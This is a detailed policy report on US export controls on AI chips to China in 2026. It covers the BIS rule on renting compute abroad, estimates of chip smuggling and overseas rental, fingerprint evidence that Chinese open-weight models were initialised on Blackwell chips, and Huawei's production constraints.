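The new limit is low. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set licensing terms for chips worldwide and allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips, so the new limit also covers clusters useful mainly for inference or smaller models.

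An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster across several buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work as a single system. A Chinese company could perhaps rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected operators, which could work for inference but not for training a frontier model.

Chip suppliers must do much of the enforcement by finding out who their customers' customers are. A supplier has to obtain a data centre's records of the checks it has made on the companies renting from it, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about any violation, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also applies to data centres that already have their chips, so an operator that starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence even if it bought the chips years ago for someone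 else. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. BIS will consider these applications case by case.

The rule has two notable gaps. Data centres may provide compute for systems that only rank or suggest products and content, such as a shopping site's recommendations, if the supplier reports it. The rule also covers only data centres outside the United States. National Law Review's guide concludes that a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia, because those chips have never left the country.

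### Five countries and the foundries

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert chips from these countries to China. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. WilmerHale points out that the exemption doesn't cover the rental limit. An American cloud company can therefore import any number of chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Chinese customers.

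BIS may add more countries to the list. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or see their companies put on the Entity List.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have AI chips made abroad. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had required foundries such as TSMC to presume that an advanced processor was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. A foundry or packaging company could do so by attesting to the finished chip's characteristics. A second National Law Review (2026) article explains that the November rule narrows these routes for designers from China, the five newly listed countries and some others, who now generally need BIS's approval first. The change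 is aimed at front companies that order chips on behalf of designers the foundry would have to refuse.

Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The repeal ends the sorting of countries into tiers and the controls on exporting model weights. BIS kept the worldwide foreign-direct product rule for advanced chips, without which it would have little control over chips from Taiwan.

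### Whether BIS can regulate renting

Lawyers doubt that BIS has the legal authority for all of this. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out remote access to a chip sends its customer none of these. BIS took that view in an advisory opinion in 2009 and again in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). More recently it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access but has passed only the House of Representatives. WilmerHale infers from this support that BIS thought it needed a new law.

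BIS's answer is to regulate the hardware. Banning chip shipments to data centres that will serve Chinese companies is much like the end-use limits BIS has imposed for years. Data centres that already have their chips are a harder case. BIS treats switching those chips to Chinese customers as a "transfer (in-country)", a legal term that covers a change in how someone uses a controlled item abroad. That may be enough when an operator switches customers. But an operator that has rented to the same Chinese company since 2024 makes no such change by continuing, and WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift.

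BIS also maintains that some of this renting was already illegal. Its October 2023 rule barred sending chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says this covered any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the compute, and it wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deals "contestable". The claims may still be effective, because companies that could face penalties for past sales have a strong reason to be cautious about new ones. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, the same threshold BIS uses.

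The courts may never settle the question. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, and companies that depend on BIS for licences probably don't want to sue the agency.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November, a day after BIS released the rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipments to China of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, then the interim chief executive, gave no reason and left such sales out of the company's forecast. The January licensing policy was still in force, so formally this was Nvidia's own decision.

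Nvidia was under heavy political pressure at the time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the company's strongest advocate of selling to China, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Huang returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board, but the China sales did not resume. In early December Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from the country.

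### Bills before Congress

The affair also helped three export control bills that had been before Congress for months. On 4 December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put all three into the annual defence bill. They are not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The administration already refuses those sales, but a president can quickly reverse a licensing policy, as happened with the H200, and could not do that to a statute. The White House also added provisions to the bill against remote access, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If those provisions pass, they may remove some of the doubt about the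 November rule.

The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies to stop sales of restricted chipmaking equipment to China, and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version would have banned ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines already in China, but lawmakers softened it to require American permission instead.

### Tracking where chips are

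The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check that exported chips haven't gone to China or another prohibited destination. One method is to have the chip answer a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not answer a server in Singapore in less than about 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the answer arrive sooner.

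The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's own staff seem to have disagreed. Congressman Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that they told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia's software also now makes it hard to argue that tracking can't be done. The company had already introduced an optional program that estimates a chip's location from network delays. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence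 software, which can track chips for government audits.

It is less clear how strict the tracking would be. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose the method, which could be only "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a data centre warned of an inspection can hide the evidence, so inspections should be random, as in nuclear arms control. Tracking of any kind would also do nothing about renting, since a chip that a Chinese company uses remotely from Beijing can be at the location listed in its export papers.

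### The Trump–Xi meeting

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rental rule took effect. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the rule that week. China had also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later that month. The meeting was friendly despite these tensions. According to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the two sides promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI.

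None of this changed the chip rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

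## How American chips still reach Chinese developers

Chinese developers buy American chips under licence, buy smuggled ones, and rent chips in other countries. Licensed sales are the easiest to measure because they appear in Nvidia's accounts. Researchers have to infer the amount of smuggling from court cases, press investigations and trade records. Rented compute is perhaps the hardest to count, since most contracts are private and the chips never enter China.

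### Licensed purchases

Much of the recent legal supply has been H20s. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of them between their introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025. Together they have the computing power of only about 220,000 H100s, though this understates their usefulness for inference, which benefits from their fast memory.

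The H200 could have added much more. IFP estimated that the licensing rule of January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the total computing power of the chips China could make that year. Actual sales seem to have been far smaller. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in its last full quarter before it stopped shipping, which would be about 70,000 chips at the H100's launch price.

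### How Epoch AI estimated smuggling

Smugglers have to divert chips from the legitimate supply chain outside China and then sell them inside the country. In April 2026, Epoch AI made separate estimates of the total smuggled, one from evidence of each step, and combined them. It counted only chips that physically entered China.

For the first step, diversion, it listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists allege that someone sent chips towards China illegally, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the H100e total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. The other involves 111,000 H100e of chips that Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company,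 imported but that appear to be missing from its sites.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors explicitly claim that servers reached China for only $510 million worth of them, though other passages of the indictment suggest that at least half of the chips did. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth arrived. It also allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China, and subtracts roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting in general.

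The biggest correction is for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of diversion has come to light, a figure influenced by research on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other kinds of smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. Its report's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60%.

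Any estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on a guess about how much has been detected. In a rough calculation, if three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, the known cases add up to about 190,000 H100e, or 150,000 after the discount for inaccurate reporting. If a quarter of all smuggling has been detected, the true total is four times as large, about 600,000. At a detection rate of 10% it would be 1.5 million, and at 80% about 190,000.

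Epoch AI did this more carefully with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range. Its diversion-side estimate had a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale side starts from the market inside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so sellers advertise and some of them talk to journalists. The calculation is roughly:

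smuggled chips = number of vendors × chips sold per vendor ÷ share of smuggled chips that pass through vendors

The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 a month later. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when Washington was blocking H20 sales, because the *Financial Times* had reported that one vendor sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors and that buyers arrange the rest themselves. The estimate based on vendors had a higher median, about 700,000 H100e, and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

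Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two sides, giving more weight to diversion because the indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that the median is roughly a third of China's total compute.

The combined range is narrower than either of the two ranges used to produce it, because a high draw from one is often paired with a low draw from the other. This is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, and they may not be, since several of the same cases appear in both. Epoch AI also calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds the roughly 300,000 H100e in the public allegations. That seems a little strong, since 5% of the results from its own diversion model fall below 180,000.

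### Other estimates and the Malaysian trade records

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. Its report, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gives a median of about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It also estimates that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

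CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. It estimated a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 by extrapolating from the sellers who said how many they had. Sellers can easily exaggerate, and two sellers can list the same chips, so CNAS calls this data "patchy and likely unreliable".

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The medians compare as follows, using the versions that Epoch AI set side by side:

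| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100e over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | starts from CNAS | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

The totals in H100e differ more than the chip counts because Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved newer chips. It assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s. The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS. (A much higher figure is also in circulation. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, attributes to Epoch AI an estimate of about two million chips, but the upper end of Epoch AI's own range is 1.1 million.)

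Trade records offer a more independent check. When Malaysia exports a server to China, both countries should record it. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI, which published this comparison in September 2026, concluded that the figures are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

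At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e. Smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the original price, so if the importers declared what they paid, the gap would represent perhaps 90,000 to 120,000 H100e. Either amount would fit comfortably within Epoch AI's total, since this is only one route. But two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different methods of valuing goods or recording cargo in transit. A gap this large in one product is suspicious, but it does not show what was in the servers.

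Procurement records show what someone bought, but they cover far fewer chips. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identifies at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth about $1.7 million, in the contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes. C4ADS says some of the buyers had ties to the military or intelligence services. The chips provide too little compute to matter to a frontier developer, but they could be useful to a weapons laboratory.

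### The missing Megaspeed chips

The estimates above depend a good deal on unproven allegations about Megaspeed's supply. According to the reporting that Epoch AI relies on, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to only about 86,000 processors. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as possibly diverted.

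In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that it had traced a GB300 NVL72, a Blackwell system the size of a large refrigerator, to a data centre in Shanghai. Thomas's *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle* says reporters found the machine in Chinese regulatory filings, where a company that provides services to Megaspeed had listed it as collateral for a loan. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed the same month over smuggling concerns. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg could not establish how the machine got to China or whether Megaspeed had diverted it. The machine contains 72 chips, so nearly all of the 50,000 would remain unexplained even if it were proven to have come from Megaspeed.

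### Renting abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not import. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips belonging to a company in Jakarta. The *Wall Street Journal* uncovered the arrangement, which lawyers said was entirely legal. ByteDance's arrangements are much larger. The *Journal* also reported plans for ByteDance to use 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. If they were all B200s, they would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s.

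Published bounds on how much computing power Chinese companies rent run from about 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The range is wide because there is no public register of who uses which chips. Counting only known leases gives too low a total because it misses the private ones, while counting all the capacity that Chinese customers might be using includes many chips that serve other people. The higher bound is about 40% of the roughly 22 million H100e that Epoch AI's figures imply existed worldwide at the end of 2025, so it is better read as a limit on what is possible than as a likely amount.

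Fernholz cites Epoch AI data showing that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of them had been B200s serving Chinese customers, the total would have been about 625,000 H100e. To rent several million H100e by then, Chinese companies would also have had to be large customers of cloud companies in other countries, perhaps including the United States.

Even the lower bound is about as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, so stopping all smuggling into China would still have left Chinese developers with access to a great deal of American compute. Before the November rule, Sam Bresnick, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that it made no sense to keep chips out of mainland China while letting Chinese companies use the same chips freely in Malaysia.

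### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Supply estimates do not show which developers get the chips. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published evidence from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It concluded that six recent models from four Chinese companies had begun training on Blackwell chips.

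The method depends on how software fills a model with random-looking numbers, which training then adjusts. PyTorch, the most widely used framework, generates these numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. The chip divides the work among parallel workers called threads. The number of threads depends on the chip's number of processing units, which differs between generations, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152.

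The number of threads a chip runs determines where each random value goes in the list of weights. Kasanmascheff gives DePue's simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. If 40 threads share the job, the first fills positions 1, 41 and 81. If 48 threads share it, the first puts the same values in positions 1, 49 and 97. Hopper chips and B200s both run 2,048 threads on each unit, for totals of 270,336 on a Hopper chip and 303,104 on a B200. The same seed therefore produces a different arrangement on each.

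Training changes most of these numbers but can leave a few unchanged. For instance, a model may have weights reserved for symbols that never appear in its training text. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced the surviving values, then tested the results on weights he had kept out of the search. A search this large will find some matches by luck. DePue calculated that the best of these would be about 8 standard deviations from what chance would normally produce. The strongest matches for the six models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations away.

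| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 |

The researchers also ran the process on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights bit for bit. Another 16 rows were very close, and training had partly changed the other 8, according to a Russian account, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced none of the rows. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values, while the B300 failed. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 rows tested from Kimi K3.

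As a further check, the researchers applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time. That result alone could not rule out an error rate of one in ten. The exact matches on physical chips are stronger evidence, because hundreds of rows are very unlikely to agree to the last bit by accident.

AMD's MI300X is one alternative explanation. It normally has 304 processing units, but DePue showed that using only 148 or 152 of them would produce the same layouts as a Blackwell. He ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using small differences in how the two companies' chips do arithmetic. The chips would give different answers for 377 of the surviving values, of which 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not repeat the test for the other five models but thinks AMD is very unlikely, since a developer would have had to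 disable half or more of each chip for no obvious reason. AMD's chip also needs an American licence for export to China, so this explanation would still involve restricted hardware.

The fingerprint shows only which kind of chip created a model's starting values. A developer could initialise a model on one Blackwell server and train it on something else, although few would have a reason to. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as saying that the match "supports, without proving" the inference that the developers also trained the models on Blackwells. They add that the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the developers got access to them or whether anyone broke the law. The six models also do not represent six separate training runs, because Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further.

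Outside checks were still limited in mid-November. DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he did not name, had verified the results. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, says that the public code then came with data for only some of the models, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. It also says that the latest models examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper chips. Those matches could reflect legal or illegal supply, because the H800, which Nvidia once sold freely in China, leaves the same pattern as the restricted H100.

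### How many chips the models needed

DePue's estimates of the number of chips are much less certain than the matches, and the researchers say they are not confident in them. He calculated them from the size of each model and the amount of training data, assuming that Blackwells did all of the training at 35% of their rated speed. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kasanmascheff reports a central estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 chips running for six to eight weeks, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500 chips. The larger Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would each have needed thousands of chips for two to three months. Press accounts differ on the total.

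Even so, the amounts are small compared with the supply. Five thousand B200s come to about 11,000 H100e, less than 2% of Epoch AI's median for smuggled compute. By the central estimate, INF Tech's rented chips in Jakarta would have been enough to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though developers also need compute to run experiments and serve customers. A policy would have to stop nearly all of the smuggling and renting to prevent a particular training run, but stopping half could still reduce China's total compute.

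### What officials and the press allege about DeepSeek and Moonshot

Before the study appeared, two of the four developers had already been accused of using Blackwells. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on Blackwells smuggled into China through other countries. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) notes that the report relied on unnamed sources. Nvidia said it had no evidence of the data centres described in the report, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. The fingerprints in the V4 models fit this account, but they would look the same if DeepSeek had rented the chips abroad.

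On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. The Information's sources said instead that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Blackwells in the data centres of two Chinese companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, neither company had enough Blackwells, so Moonshot had to link servers across data centres.

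Both accounts could be true, and the fingerprint in Kimi K3 can't show which chips Moonshot used to train it. The difference matters legally. Moonshot may have been allowed to rent chips in Thailand at the time, but Washington has never approved a sale of Blackwells to China, so any in a Chinese data centre must have got there without permission.

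## Chips made in China

Chinese developers can also buy Chinese-made chips, mainly Huawei's Ascends. SMIC makes most of the newer processors for them, and CXMT is starting to supply the memory. Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others design AI chips too, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produces roughly 80% of China's domestic AI compute. American controls on equipment and memory limit how many Ascends can be made and how fast they are, and Huawei's software keeps developers from using all of that speed.

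### Lithography and yield

Without EUV machines, SMIC can't print the finest features in one exposure. It has to expose the same layer several times with different patterns, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects both companies to improve, with TSMC's transistor density staying about twice SMIC's through 2030.

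China is trying to build its own EUV machines. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built one using parts from older ASML machines. Developing it into a machine that runs reliably in a factory could take years, and Epoch AI doesn't expect results until after 2030.

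SMIC also loses many of the processors it makes. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put its yield, the share of chips that work, at below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. Large processors suffer most because one defect can ruin the whole die (the piece of silicon that does the computing). If defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−D × A)

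where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 mm². With the same density of defects, a die of 800 mm² would yield only 12%.

Huawei has switched to smaller dies, probably to improve its yields. The Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. Since more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, Huawei would get over three times as many working dies per wafer, though each has less room for circuits.

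Huawei's long-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei is starting with phone chips and plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030. By 2031 it hopes to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process without EUV. Stacking makes the yield problem worse, because one bad layer can spoil the stack. In Epoch AI's example, if Huawei doesn't test the dies before joining them, about half of the stacked phone chips would work, but only 1% of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would. Nvidia will probably be stacking denser dies by 2028. Still, most of the machines for joining dies fall outside the export controls, so stacking is easier for China to pursue than EUV.

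### Memory and the smallest limit

A chip needs both processor dies and memory, so the scarcer of the two determines how many chips Huawei can assemble:

chips = the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The 910C has two dies and 128 gigabytes of HBM, which takes eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. If Huawei had 2 million working dies and 4.8 million stacks, it would have enough dies for 1 million chips but enough stacks for only 600,000, leaving 800,000 dies unused. In that case, better yields at SMIC would not increase the number of chips. Every eight extra stacks would add one chip, until Huawei had 8 million stacks and ran out of dies.

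SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that Huawei could make millions of chips in one year and then run short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the next. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American controls on it took effect. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910Cs, or 1.3 million if 20% fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on smugglers and on two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC.

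The memory maker CXMT is expanding fast. SemiAnalysis forecasts, which Epoch AI uses, put its wafer starts for HBM at 5,000 a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. But its memory is about two generations behind the best.

Processors have been less scarce partly because Huawei got many from Taiwan. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million of wafers from TSMC, apparently through a Chinese company called Sophgo. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of more than 2 million dies. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and says it has followed the rules. When investigators took apart a 910C, they found TSMC processors and Korean memory, so Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what China can make alone.

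Huawei has responded to the memory shortage by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. The Ascend 950PR seems to use something closer to the cheap memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in quantity. Its memory transfers 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT version. The 950PR is meant for processing prompts, where slow memory matters less, so Huawei can save its HBM for chips that generate answers.

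### Software and very large systems

Software doesn't affect how many chips Huawei can make, but it does affect how much work they do:

useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

Nvidia has been improving CUDA for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much younger, and developers often complain that it crashes and is poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move their code. Good software can matter as much as a new generation of chips. In a SemiAnalysis test cited by Epoch AI, the same Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text with one inference program as with another.

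Huawei's CANN software may improve quickly if more Chinese developers have to use it. They would find its faults, and Huawei could fix them and design later chips around the models its customers are building. Epoch AI thinks this could happen but says Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

Huawei is more competitive when it links large numbers of chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascends over fast connections, while Nvidia's usual rack joins 72 chips, and Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 in late 2026. In Nvidia's rack, any chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide this across thousands of chips, so messages between distant chips share links that can become congested. The system works well only if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how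 well the software does this.

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

In a study updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. The difference in compute is much larger. An Ascend 950 does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's 2022 H100. Huawei's production would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make a little under 4% as much compute, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

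Epoch AI worked out the 1.5 million from the memory that Huawei could get:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The number of 950PRs comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling estimate relies on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls it "highly speculative". But the total matches the 1.5 million that, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, Huawei expects to ship.

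Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. This estimate assumes that memory remains the tightest limit on production and that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also assumes that Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in 2027 and 2028. On these assumptions, Huawei makes the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

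The 1% figure understates what China could make without foreign memory because it excludes the 950PR. In 2026, the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM come to about 120,000 H100e, and the 950PRs would add about 380,000 H100e, for a total of about 2% of Nvidia's output. Huawei could keep making chips without HBM, though its published plans through 2029 do not suggest that it will.

More Chinese memory will also help Huawei less than one might expect. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computation per gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power is almost 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but its chips do 9 times as much computation per gigabyte, so the gap is still about 100 times. Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for inference, with 3.2% of Nvidia's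 total in 2028.

Smuggling HBM would do little to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would make only 11% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100s. That would still be far behind Nvidia, but it is more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026 and would be enough to run a great many AI systems.

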